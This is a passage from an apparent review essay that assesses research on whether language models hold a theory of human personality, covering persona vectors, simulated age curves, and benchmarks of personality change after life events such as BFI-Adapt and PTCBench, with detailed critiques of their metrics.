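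Geng and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 385 vectors differ most. Two directions accounted for 59 percent of the variation. One separated knowledgeable, precise and diligent characters from ignorant, vague and lazy ones, and the other separated warm, kind and cheerful characters from cold, cruel and gloomy ones. These closely match the intellectual and social dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in people, although Geng and colleagues built each vector without information about the other traits.

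### How much the character names matter

The agreement was weaker when the prompts contained no character names. Geng and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three gave a usable vector.

| Prompt contains | Mantel correlation, 220 traits | Scales with enough usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | .635 | 255 of 402 |
| Character only | .707 | 310 of 402 |
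| Character and trait | .775 | 385 of 402 |

Naming a character in the prompt helped partly because post-training makes a model reluctant to act out bad traits. When the prompt named only the trait, 18 of the 54 scales with a morally harmful end failed because the model gave too few answers that clearly showed that end. None failed when the prompt named both a character and the trait.

But names may also make the agreement look better than it is, because the researchers chose the characters from the same human ratings that they used for the comparison. If the characters people rate as most cunning are also cold, a model that imitates them will produce cold answers as well as cunning ones, and the vector for cunning will include some coldness. The human correlation between the two traits then enters the model's table through the choice of characters. The trait-only figure of .635, which is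 still far above chance, avoids this problem, so it is the safer estimate of what the model has learned about traits in general.

Geng and colleagues then tested the vectors on text the model had not written. They ran quotations from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts through the network and compared the activations with each trait vector. The profiles correlated with people's ratings at a median of .33 across all 385 traits, and at .40 across the 195 traits on which the model and people agreed most. The model may have recognised some famous lines, which would have made the test easier.

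The clearest failures involved characters whose way of speaking differed from their personality. People rated Little John, Robin Hood's companion, as warm, but he scored as cold and self-interested because his lines are blunt. When measured on dialogue, these vectors mainly capture how a character sounds. So a calmer projection for the nurse at 54 could mean only that the model gives older women a calmer way of talking.

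### When the directions form

Geng and colleagues studied one model and did not test whether the model uses these directions when it writes. Steering experiments are a more direct test, because researchers change the activations and see how the text changes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used steering to find out when persona vectors form. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in pretraining, the first round of training on predicting text. They looked for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 of these copies.

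A model trained only to predict text does not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave it passages to continue. Each passage described a man called Alex as having a trait, such as malice or kindness, and then began a situation, for example "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The rest of the method was the same, except that the judge also discarded incoherent text.

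Working vectors could be extracted after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. Copies of the model saved earlier could not write well enough for the method to work, so the vectors may form even sooner. The personas developed at different rates. Evil was easy to induce early on, while humour was still difficult at the end of pretraining.

Pushing a network in any direction might disturb its output, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered with random vectors and with vectors built from shuffled labels. These somewhat reduced sycophancy but had almost no effect on the other traits. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

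The early vectors were rough versions of the later ones. At the earliest point where extraction worked, their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was about 0.3. It then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. The content of the personas also changed, and the answers used to compute the evil vector came to include more sadism.

Even so, vectors from early pretraining could still steer the post-trained model, though later ones worked better. Post-training mostly changed how readily the traits appeared. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce mainly when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. These results support the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines characters the network can already simulate. The main results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although only vectors from late in its pretraining could make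 the post-trained version noticeably more evil. The findings may not generalize, since they cover only four traits in two fairly small models.

A trait also has no single correct vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three vectors for evil, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. Each vector raised the judge's average score for evil in the model's text from about 2 out of 100 to between 11 and 14, yet the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. A researcher who measures a persona with one vector may therefore miss a change that another vector for the same trait would reveal.

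### From traits that go together to traits that change

Together, these studies give good evidence that models have at least a rough implicit personality theory. This theory links traits that a persona has at one moment, such as kindness and generosity, but does not cover how those traits develop, for example whether a kind persona will be kinder in thirty years.

The data don't record how traits change over time. The quiz that Geng and colleagues used has one average rating per trait for each character across the whole story, so a character who is timid in the first book and brave in the last ends up near the middle of the scale. The prompts for persona vectors contrast an evil Alex with a kind one, but they don't compare Alex at different ages.

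Researchers also can't work out how traits change over time from the correlations between them. If every nurse in a group gained 0.4 points in conscientiousness over ten years, the correlations between conscientiousness and other traits would stay the same. Two models could therefore produce the same correlations even if one portrayed people as becoming more conscientious with age and the other portrayed them as becoming less so.

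The relationship between two traits across people can differ from how they change over a lifetime. Outgoing people tend to be somewhat less anxious than reserved people, so a model that used only this link would make the nurse more outgoing as she grew calmer. But in the panel data that Wright and colleagues combined, neuroticism and extraversion both fall between ages 15 and 90. A model that reproduces both declines must have learned something about ageing beyond how traits correlate across people. The exaggerated correlations that Liu and colleagues found suggest that a model might get this wrong by changing other traits whenever one changes.

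Persona vectors could still help to measure such changes. Geng and colleagues propose tracing how a character's disposition changes across successive passages of a story. A researcher could also have a model answer the same questions as the nurse at 24 and at 54, in separate conversations, and compare the projections for each trait. Projections have no natural unit, so the researcher would have to convert the difference into standard deviations or questionnaire points before comparing it with human data.

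## How simulated people differ with age

The simplest test of whether a model can predict how people change is to create simulated people of many ages, give each a personality questionnaire, and plot the average score on each trait against age. Researchers then compare these curves with those for real people. A model that fails badly probably represents people of different ages poorly. Passing is weaker evidence that the model can project how one person develops, because the simulated 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds are different people.

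### Building a population from a census

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, ran this test on one model, DeepSeek-V3. They took each persona's basic facts, such as age, sex, education, occupation and income, from a 1994 US census dataset, keeping combinations of these facts about as common as in the real population. The model then expanded each set of facts into a profile by adding plausible details. For example, it explained one divorced man's long working hours by writing that he had chosen to live alone and devote himself to his job.

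The same model then played each persona and filled in the IPIP-NEO-120, a Big Five questionnaire. It answered only about 50 items when given all 120 at once, so Bai and colleagues split the questionnaire into six batches of 20.

They repeated the test under four conditions, with 600 samples in each:

- The standard condition used the expanded census profiles.
- The honesty condition used the same profiles, but told the model not to try to appear perfect or overly positive in its answers.
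- In the narrative condition, the model took the part of a novelist and wrote each persona as a character with memories, fears and relationships, in at least 2,000 words.
- The fiction condition dropped the census and used literary characters invented by human authors, with profiles from the online database Wikidata.

Bai and colleagues compared age curves using the Euclidean distance. They squared the gap between two curves at each age, added up the squares and took the square root. The last column combines the five trait distances in the same way. Smaller numbers mean a closer fit.

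| Condition | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2 | 21.1 | 28.7 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 70.3 |
| Honesty | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 63.5 |
| Narrative | 10.0 | 30.8 | 11.9 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 51.2 |
| Fiction | 4.9 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 |

In the standard condition, extraversion and openness fell much more steeply with age than they do in people. The personas were also too agreeable and conscientious, and their neuroticism was too low and hardly varied with age. Asking for honesty made the personas somewhat less idealized but slightly worsened the fit for extraversion and openness. Narrative profiles greatly improved the fit for neuroticism and openness. Bai and colleagues write that these profiles also corrected extraversion, but it was further from the human curve than in any of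 the other three conditions. The fictional characters fitted best on every trait, especially neuroticism and conscientiousness.

### A small distance can hide the wrong trend

These distances combine errors in a curve's level with errors in its shape. Suppose people's average conscientiousness is 50 at age 20, 52 at 40 and 54 at 60. A model that gives 60, 62 and 64 has the right trend but is 10 points too high at every age, so its distance from the human curve is √(10² + 10² + 10²) = 17.3. A model that gives 54, 52 and 50 has the trend backwards, but its distance is only √(4² + 0² + 4²) = 5.7.

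In an early study, *Agentic Society*, Bai, Sun and Yin (2024) gave GLM-4 about 60 census-based personas and compared the results with averages from a British and a German panel. They concluded that only extraversion came close to the human data. But GLM-4's extraversion scores went up and down from one age group to the next, while the British averages fell steadily. Across the six age groups from 16 to 69, the GLM-4 and British averages correlate at only .07 for extraversion, compared with .80 for conscientiousness, where GLM-4 scored about 42 points too high. With roughly ten personas per age group, neither correlation is reliable, but in these data GLM-4 did not match the age trend better for extraversion than for conscientiousness, even though its extraversion scores were closer to the human averages.

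Part of the 42-point gap may also come from a difference in units. The human averages for all five traits are close to 50, which suggests that psychologists had rescaled them so that the average person scores 50, whereas GLM-4's scores came straight from the questionnaire software.

The human curve is also less settled than the method requires. In the 2025 paper, Bai and colleagues assume that all populations share an age curve, but the averages in *Agentic Society* show neuroticism falling with age in Britain and rising in Germany. They also name two different sources for their human data: a large dataset for the same questionnaire and a study comparing Asian international students with European Americans.

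### Is there a scaling law?

Bai and colleagues conclude that they have found a scaling law: the more detailed and realistic the profile, the closer the simulated personalities come to human ones. In machine learning, a scaling law is normally a formula fitted to many measurements. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, for instance, used 85 models trained with computing budgets that differed by up to a factor of 100. They fitted

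log L ≈ β log C + α

where L is a model's error on a task, C is the computing power used to train it, and α and β are constants. With such a formula, researchers can estimate the error at a budget nobody has tried.

The evidence from Bai and colleagues consists of four conditions ordered by fit. They did not measure detail, and they note that the length of a text is a poor guide to it. The honesty condition differed from the standard one only in the instructions for the questionnaire, so comparing the two cannot show an effect of detail. The fiction condition used an entirely different population. Its profiles came from Wikidata, which mostly stores short facts, so they may well have contained less detail than a 2,000-word story, although the model had probably read about many of the characters in training.

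Much of the improvement is more likely due to human authors having invented the fictional characters. Bai and colleagues point out that when a model writes the profiles, its bias toward pleasant people affects both the profiles and the answers. Novels contain many cowards, bullies and anxious people, and these characters would bring the average trait levels closer to those of real people whether or not the model had learned anything about ageing.

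A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of detail. Bai and colleagues took five personas, cut each profile down to a sentence, and gave each version the questionnaire 300 times. They then checked whether a clustering program could tell the personas apart by their scores. With the short profiles, it could not separate a 23-year-old woman from a 21-year-old woman starting her career (an agreement of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the full profiles, agreement rose to 0.92. Detail made these personas more distinct, which matters for following one of them over time, but the researchers did not test whether it made them more like real people.

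### The checks Bai and colleagues reject

Psychologists normally check a questionnaire before using it to compare groups. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether answers correlate as the theory of the traits predicts, for example whether people who agree with one item about tidiness tend to agree with the others. Researchers also use it to test measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the trait in the same way in each group. Without invariance, people from different groups who get the same score may differ in the trait.

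Bai and colleagues argue that these checks are too strict for language models. Human samples from different countries often fail them, so a model could improve for years and still fail. They say the field needs a measure that shows progress while the simulations are still poor.

Bai and colleagues are right that a failed check does not make a simulation useless. But factor analysis produces numerical measures of fit, which researchers could track across conditions just as they track distances. The distances also depend on the assumption that Bai and colleagues decline to test. Suppose a model lowers every older persona's liking for loud parties but leaves warmth and assertiveness unchanged. Average extraversion would fall with age, as it does in people, but for a different reason, and only comparing the separate items would reveal this. Liu and colleagues found exaggerated correlations between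 models' questionnaire answers, which is a reason to expect such differences.

### Age stereotypes can produce an age curve

A model could produce a perfect age curve without any idea of how a person changes. It needs only a picture of the typical 20-year-old and another of the typical 60-year-old, and some of these pictures are partly accurate. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, summarizes psychological research which found that people tend to see older adults as warm but not very competent. A model that applied the warmth part of this stereotype would make its personas more agreeable with age, and people in the panel data also become more agreeable as they get older.

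Stereotypes are easier to detect where they conflict with the facts. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, used a survey of four European countries in which adults under 35 were lonelier than those 65 and over. Three models answered the same questions while playing a person from a given country and age group. Mistral Small 4 made the older group lonelier in France, Italy and Poland with every prompt wording tested, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly made the younger group lonelier in all four countries.

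On a scale from 3 to 9, older Italians scored 0.89 points lower than younger ones, but when GPT-5.6 Terra played individual Italians, the older ones scored 0.65 points higher. When Li and colleagues instead asked the model to estimate how scores were distributed in each age group, its estimates put the older group 0.85 points lower, nearly matching the actual difference. A test that uses only personas can therefore miss what a model can state about age.

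Models also seem to portray old age in similar ways. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 photographs were, as a young, a middle-aged and an older adult. The effect of the age instruction on each photograph's rating correlated .43 on average between pairs of models. After adjustment for how pleasant people found the photographs in general, the effect correlated only .03 with the differences between younger and older human raters. Noise in the human ratings limited this correlation to about .6 at most. Only 41 of the 822 human raters were 60 or older, but the result held under several other ways of estimating the human differences.

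Both studies concern feelings rather than the Big Five. Models also do not always exaggerate age differences. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a seven-year-old persona asked for coffee when tired, and elderly personas behaved much like middle-aged ones.

### How to separate stereotype from development

Development is change within one persona as it ages, for example from 20 to 60. To study it, a researcher could write a few hundred personas aged 20 who differ widely on each trait, and have the model answer the questionnaire as each of them. In new conversations, the researcher would give the model the same descriptions, add that forty years have passed, and repeat the questionnaire. The prompt should not mention anything that happened in between, since an event such as a retirement or a divorce could affect the answers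 separately from age. Repeating the questionnaire at 20 would show how much scores vary when no time has passed, and a separate set of personas written at 60 from the start would give the ordinary age curve.

The most informative result would be how strongly a persona's score at 60 depends on its score at 20. Suppose average extraversion falls from 3.4 to 3.1 on a five-point scale between those ages, and one nurse starts a point above the average while another starts a point below it. The table shows their expected scores under three patterns, the last two of which assume that the spread of scores stays the same.

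| | At 20 | At 60 if only the age matters | At 60 if everyone shifts equally | At 60 if rank-order stability is .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing nurse | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Reserved nurse | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

All three patterns give the same age curve. If only age matters, the model has replaced both nurses with its typical 60-year-old. If everyone shifts equally, it has kept the nurses distinct but applied the same change to both. The last column is closest to the human data over 50 years. Real people's scores would also vary widely around these expected values.

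Running the test backwards would check whether the model's projections are coherent. If the model projects that 20-year-old personas will be less outgoing at 60, it should describe 60-year-old personas as having been more outgoing at 20. The average changes in the two directions should roughly cancel out if the two groups of personas are comparable.

### Simulations that follow the same people

Several recent studies use panel data or simulate whole lives, but none described here runs this test. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds simulated respondents from only the 2023 wave of a German panel that began in 1984.

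In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used people's earlier answers in a Dutch panel to predict their answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questionnaires, which include personality, the best personas matched 54 percent of answers, compared with 48 percent for a model that knew nothing about the respondent. Questions about leisure and personality were among the hardest. The earlier answers came from different questionnaires, so the models were inferring more about each person rather than estimating how that person had changed.

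Ziems and colleagues came closer to testing how well models predict change. They gave models a person's answers from up to five waves of an American panel, starting in 1986, and had them predict that person's answer to a question in 2019. The best of the 35 larger models they tested was right 65 percent of the time, and they estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. The models had no post-training and at most 70 billion parameters, so current systems may do better. A model can score well on this task by predicting that people will repeat their earlier answers.

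In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured change over time. They simulated 100 members of a British panel over 15 waves, keeping a record of each person's life events and training a small addition to the network for each person after every wave. They then compared how answers shifted between neighbouring waves in the simulation and in the panel, using a measure that is 0 when the shifts match exactly. In one model, the figure fell from 0.39 with a fixed profile to 0.33 with the life history. Two other models also improved, though one improvement was too small to rule out chance. The questions were survey items, not a Big Five questionnaire, and the model learned each year's events from the panel. The result therefore shows how well a simulation can use a record of someone's life, but not how the model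 would project that person's development without one.

Simulations of invented lives often tell the model in advance how a persona should develop. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) simulates personas' lives one year at a time, but its prompts include research findings on how people respond to events such as losing a job. *MemoryForge* (2026) starts with a finished identity and has a model invent the milestones that would make it plausible. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) examines more directly whether a persona's personality changes, but through life events rather than the passage of years.

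## How simulated people change after life events

Researchers at first judged how simulated people change after life events largely by whether the changes looked believable. *Evolving Agents* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten people who planned their days, met one another and developed new traits in response to events. Benjamin, who was shy, set out to talk to people more, enjoyed it and became more outgoing. The characters took a Big Five questionnaire, and 30 human judges also rated the changes and found them believable. The judges presumably shared popular beliefs about how people change, so their approval doesn't show that real people would change in the same way.

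*Do AI Personas Grow?* applies a stricter standard. Its benchmark, BFI-Adapt, gives personas a questionnaire before and after a life event and compares the direction of each change with findings from studies of people.

### Two questionnaires and an event

The researchers wrote 100 personas by combining two genders, five continents and ten personality types. Each type is very high or very low on one Big Five trait and moderate on the other four. The descriptions give no ages and never name the traits. A highly conscientious persona, for instance, is described as planning each day carefully and keeping detailed to-do lists.

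Each persona then goes through the same steps for each of eleven events:

1. The model answers all 44 items of the BFI as the persona.
2. In a separate conversation, it reads a short message about the event, such as "You've retired. Today was your last day at work after decades." It then writes about how the persona feels.
3. With the message and its own reflection still in view, but not its earlier answers, it fills in the BFI again.
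4. Software subtracts the first score on each trait from the second.

Each trait score is the average of its items on the five-point scale, so changing one answer by one point moves extraversion or neuroticism (eight items each) by 0.125, agreeableness or conscientiousness (nine each) by 0.111, and openness (ten) by 0.1. The researchers treat a change of 0.1 or less as noise, so a one-point change in a single answer counts as movement on every trait except openness.

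In BFI-Adapt, no simulated time passes between the event and the second questionnaire. In the human studies that Bühler and colleagues combined, the two questionnaires were almost two and a half years apart on average. BFI-Adapt measures how a persona answers on the day of its wedding or redundancy, which may differ from how the model would portray the same persona years later.

### How the scoring works

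The researchers paired eleven life events with five personality traits and took the expected change for each of the 55 pairs from a 2017 book chapter by the psychologist Jule Specht. In the chapter, 27 pairs have a definite direction, such as lower conscientiousness after retirement, and 26 have no strong change. For the other two, extraversion and openness after a change of career, the direction depends on the new job.

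The match rate for a pair is the number of personas that moved in the expected direction divided by the number that moved at all. After retirement, a median of 64 percent of personas across models became more conscientious and 7 percent became less so. Because the expected change was a decrease, these medians give a match rate of 7 / (64 + 7), or about 10 percent.

BFI-Adapt also ranks models by a composite score. For each of the 27 pairs, it is

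score = κ × (2 × DCR − 1)

if most of the changed answers moved in the expected direction, and zero otherwise. Here κ (Cohen's kappa) measures how well the two sets of answers agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. DCR, the directional consistency ratio, is the share of changed answers that moved in the more common direction. If κ is 0.8 and 85 of 100 changed answers moved the right way, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The composite is the average over all 27 pairs.

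The main experiment tested eleven models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Of these, Gemini had the highest composite score, 0.348, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the lowest, 0.071. Two of the three smaller open models that the researchers added to the ranking scored below 0.05.

### Movement without much aim

Personas changed about as often on traits that an event affects in people as on other traits, which suggests that the models did not capture each event's specific effects. For the median event-trait pair with an expected direction of change, between 44 and 84 percent of personas changed, depending on the model, compared with between 42 and 82 percent for the median pair without one. The two figures differed by no more than five percentage points in any model.

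Taken together, the models matched the direction of change hardly more often than chance. The researchers, who required a minimum margin for a match, count 14 of the 27 directions as matched and 13 as reversed. A simple majority count gives 15 matches, 11 reversals and one tie. Individual models matched between 13 and 19 directions.

The models matched the expected direction of change more often for some events than for others. Among personas whose scores changed after starting a job, the share that changed in the expected direction ranged from 49 percent in GPT-5.3-chat to 96 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. The models also did fairly well on promotion, at 53 to 86 percent. They failed most clearly on retirement, where the share was 0 to 39 percent, with a median of 11.5 percent. In every model, most retirees whose scores changed became more conscientious rather than less.

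### The pattern behind the answers

The table below shows the percentage of personas that rose on each trait minus the percentage that fell, calculated from the medians across the eleven models. An arrow marks an expected direction in BFI-Adapt.

| Event | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation | −17 ↓ | +9 | +18 ↑ | −11 ↓ | −11 |
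| Starting work | −19 | +16 | +51 ↑ | −20 ↓ | −24 |
| Career change | −20 | +6 | +40 | −15 | −2 |
| Promotion | −2 | +18 | +64 ↑ | −33 ↓ | −21 ↑ |
| Unemployment | −10 | +11 ↓ | +35 ↓ | +26 | −28 ↓ |
| Retirement | −28 | +22 | +57 ↓ | −40 | −47 |
| New relationship | −3 ↑ | +15 ↓ | +5 | −20 ↓ | −9 |
| Marriage | 0 ↓ | +19 ↓ | +20 | −33 ↓ | −31 ↓ |
| Divorce | −23 | −10 ↑ | +14 | +52 | −32 ↑ |
| Childbirth | −10 ↓ | +23 | +11 ↓ | +16 | −28 |
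| Chronic illness | −17 ↓ | 0 | +16 ↓ | +35 ↑ | −37 ↓ |

After each of the eleven events, more personas rose than fell in conscientiousness, while the opposite was true of openness. Extraversion fell or stayed level, and agreeableness rose after nine events. Only neuroticism clearly depended on the event, rising after unemployment, divorce, childbirth and illness and falling after the other seven.

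Simulated people become more responsible and less curious whatever happens to them, and stressful events also make them anxious. The first two changes closely resemble ordinary ageing. *Do AI Personas Grow?* doesn't make that comparison, but averaging each column gives +30 for conscientiousness, +12 for agreeableness, −4 for neuroticism, −14 for extraversion and −25 for openness. All five averages have the same sign as the net changes between ages 15 and 90 in the panels that Wright and colleagues combined. A model asked what an event did to someone may be answering partly as if the person had simply grown older.

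But the changes agree only in direction, and the prompts include no ages or references to years passing. The pattern could also come from tone. A persona that has just written a serious paragraph about its future may then describe itself as dutiful, and as less talkative and imaginative. Giving the personas ages would help separate the two explanations, because people's conscientiousness rises mostly in early adulthood, whereas a serious tone should affect personas aged 25 and 65 alike.

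The subject of work seems to be a third influence on conscientiousness, whether the persona is taking on a job's duties or giving them up. The five largest increases followed the five events about jobs: promotion, retirement, starting work, changing career and losing a job. No other event produced an increase above +20. This influence could explain why conscientiousness rose after retirement, even though retirement ends a job's daily demands. The message about retirement mentions decades of work, which may suggest a diligent person. A message set a year into retirement, with no mention of those decades, would test this.

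### A rule that ignores the event

The match count looks even worse compared with a rule that doesn't depend on the event. Under this rule, agreeableness and conscientiousness always rise, and extraversion, neuroticism and openness always fall. It matches 16 of the 27 expected directions, two more than the researchers' count for the models together. Of the eleven individual models, five match more than 16, one matches exactly 16, and five match fewer.

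The rule would also rank first. The composite doesn't measure how far a persona moves, and κ is higher when most answers stay the same. If a script changed one answer per trait by one point in these directions for every persona, κ would be roughly 0.9 and the composite about 0.9 × 16/27 = 0.53, well above Gemini's 0.348. A model can therefore score high on BFI-Adapt without understanding how particular events affect people.

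### How firm are the expected directions?

Many of the expected directions are uncertain. The meta-analysis by Bühler and colleagues covered the events behind 20 of the 27, and it found a statistically significant effect for only five of those. For conscientiousness after retirement, it found an average change of −0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.21. Some individual studies have found a decline, but the combined evidence is compatible with a decline, an increase or no change.

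The source for the retirement result is also doubtful. *Do AI Personas Grow?* cites a Dutch study from 2019 for the decline in conscientiousness. In their summary of earlier research, Bühler and colleagues instead report that this study found changes in emotional stability, openness and agreeableness, and they cite a German study from 2011 for the decline. All the models do reverse the expected direction, but this is weaker evidence that they are wrong about people than it first appears.

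The eight significant effects in the meta-analysis are a firmer standard for comparison, but there are far fewer of them. The models' majority direction matches six: higher conscientiousness after a first job, a new relationship and a divorce, lower openness after marriage, lower neuroticism after graduation, and lower extraversion after the birth of a child. It fails to match the two effects for unemployment. The models make people more anxious and more conscientious after they lose their jobs, whereas the human averages moved slightly the other way on both traits.

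By this standard, the models' success rate rises from about half to three quarters, but the rule that ignores events gets seven of the eight effects right. Some of these effects may reflect ageing, which would favour a rule that imitates it. Under both standards, it remains unclear whether the models' predictions reflect anything about most events beyond a general tendency.

### Size: a band one step wide

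The researchers also tested whether personas changed by a realistic amount. They took 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations as the human range for the effect of an event, which is 0.035 to 0.14 points for a trait standard deviation of 0.7. Only 11 to 16 percent of the models' responses fell within this range, and the researchers conclude that models rarely get the size of the change right.

The band is very hard to hit because the questionnaire lets a trait score change only in steps of 0.1 to 0.125 points, and two steps exceed the band's upper limit of 0.14. A persona lands in the band only if its answers move by exactly one net step in the expected direction. The category for changes that are too small, from 0 up to 0.035, contains only personas whose score did not change.

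The band also describes the average change in a group, but the researchers apply it to one persona at a time. Real individuals would rarely fall within it either. Suppose an event raises a nine-item trait by an average of 0.1 standard deviations (0.07 points), and individual changes are normally distributed. The standard deviation of these changes is about 0.44 points if scores before and after the event correlate at .80, and about 0.59 points if they correlate at .64, the average in the meta-analysis. The last column below shows the resulting range, with scores rounded to the questionnaire's steps.

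| Change relative to the expected direction | Label in BFI-Adapt | Models | People, by this calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction | Reversed | 21–40% | 39–42% |
| No change | Under-shift | 15–54% | 7–10% |
| One step | In range | 11–16% | 7–10% |
| Two steps or more | Overshoot | 10–32% | 41–43% |

By this measure, people would be in range less often than the models' personas, and reversed at least as often as those of most models. The models differ from people mainly in that more of their personas don't change at all and fewer make large changes in the expected direction.

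A fairer test of the size of the changes would compare the average change across personas with the average change in people. In the panel data of Haehner and colleagues, the average effect of an event on a trait was about 0.035 points. If 100 personas changed by different amounts but averaged 0.035, the model would have reproduced the human effect, even though nearly all of them might fail the test in BFI-Adapt.

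### Spread: levels or changes?

For each model, event and trait, the researchers also calculated the standard deviation of the 100 personas' changes. The median was 0.19 points. They compared this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 points and concluded that models compress individual differences three- to fourfold.

The human range seems to measure how much people's scores differ at one time rather than how much their changes differ. Its midpoint is close to 0.7, which is the usual standard deviation of trait scores on a five-point scale and also the standard deviation of the personas' scores before the event. The researchers cite two meta-analyses of average change for the range, but they don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they derived it.

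It is better to compare the models' 0.19 with the two estimates of the spread of people's changes, 0.44 and 0.59 points, which are 2.3 and 3.1 times as large. Both estimates assume that the trait has a standard deviation of 0.7 on each occasion, so a correlation of .80 gives 0.7 × √0.4 ≈ 0.44. The higher estimate falls within the range used in BFI-Adapt, so that range may be roughly right even though it seems to measure something else.

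This comparison is still biased against the models, because people answer questionnaires with more random error. If, for illustration, error alone limited the correlation between two sittings to .85, it would account for a standard deviation of 0.38 points in people's changes. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of 0.22 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the compression could be anywhere from slight to more than twofold. People in the panels also went through years of other experiences between questionnaires, whereas nothing else happens to the personas.

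The design of the personas may also narrow the spread. The hundred personas share ten personality types, and each type has an extreme score on only one trait. If a model responds the same way regardless of a persona's gender and continent, it in effect simulates ten people. Richer biographies might produce more varied reactions. Models may well understate how much people differ in their responses to an event, but BFI-Adapt cannot establish by how much.

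### Men, women and continents

Gender and continent made almost no difference to how personas changed. The researchers split the personas into ten groups by gender and continent and took the median change in each group. The standard deviation across the ten medians was typically 0.044 points, less than half the effect of changing one answer. No difference between men and women, or between continents, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

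The researchers count this lack of demographic differences as a departure from human behaviour, because studies of people often report such differences, but in larger analyses they are tiny. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* includes a new analysis of eight panels with 90,934 people, which tested psychological and demographic characteristics as well as features of the events. The typical characteristic explained only 0.16 percent of the variation in how people's traits changed. An experiment with 100 personas could not detect an effect that small, so finding none is compatible with the human evidence. BFI-Adapt also leaves out age, one of the few characteristics that mattered consistently across panels.

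### Noise, wording and choices

To check whether the changes were more than noise, the researchers ran further tests on eight models. Only one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was among the eleven models in the main experiment, so the checks are indirect for the other ten.

When the eight models filled in the questionnaire twice with no event, trait scores changed by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points in either direction. After an event and a reflection, they changed by 0.100 to 0.237 points, or 1.6 to 9 times as much depending on the model. Reading about the event caused most of the change. In three models, including GPT-5.5, personas that also wrote a reflection changed slightly less than those that didn't.

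The pattern also held when the messages were independently paraphrased, with the average change on a trait keeping the same sign in 80 to 93 percent of the 55 pairs. It partly held after a change of subject. After three short questions about scheduling, the weather and office supplies, 63 to 85 percent of the clear changes were still in the same direction, though three questions are a very brief delay.

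Changes in personas' questionnaire scores were only weakly related to changes in their decisions. Before and after each event, the model made ten decisions as the persona, two for each trait, in situations with a fixed scoring key. The correlation ranged from .003 to .105 and was reliably above zero in only three of the eight models. This fits the gap between self-reports and behaviour that earlier experiments found, but the test could have missed a closer link. Two decisions per trait give only a rough score, and personas faced different decisions before and after the event, which added more noise.

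The checks also omit an important control, a conversation about an uneventful day. The retest without an event has no intervening conversation, while every other condition has a message about a major event. Personas might also have become more conscientious and less open after describing an uneventful day. If so, the part of the pattern common to all eleven events would be an effect of having any conversation before the questionnaire. The changes in neuroticism are harder to explain this way, since neuroticism rises after some events and falls after others.

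### Larger changes in PTCBench

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, found much larger changes. They tested four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b) and two agent frameworks (AutoGen and CAMEL), which are software that surrounds a model with instructions, memory and tools. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The systems answered the NEO-FFI before and after reading that they were going through one of six life events or were in one of six kinds of place. In most tests, they had no assigned persona and were told to be themselves, so the results largely describe the Assistant persona.

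Each NEO-FFI score in this study is the sum of twelve answers and ranges from 12 to 60. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3. These are changes of about 1.0 and 0.9 per answer on a five-point scale, well over a standard deviation among people. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by 16 to 18 points after unemployment and after graduation. Yu and colleagues conclude that models capture the direction of human change but greatly exaggerate its size, especially in agent frameworks.

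The most extreme effect sizes in the study are not comparable to human ones. For Gemini's extraversion after divorce, the standardized change is −18.5. Among people, a standard deviation of 0.7 on the five-point scale is about 8.4 points on the NEO-FFI sum, so a change that large would be a fall of 155 points on a scale with a range of 48. Yu and colleagues must have divided by something much smaller, probably the variation between repeated runs of the same model. If so, the figure is large because Gemini answered very consistently, which makes even a moderate change look huge. The raw changes in points are a better guide to how much the simulated people changed.

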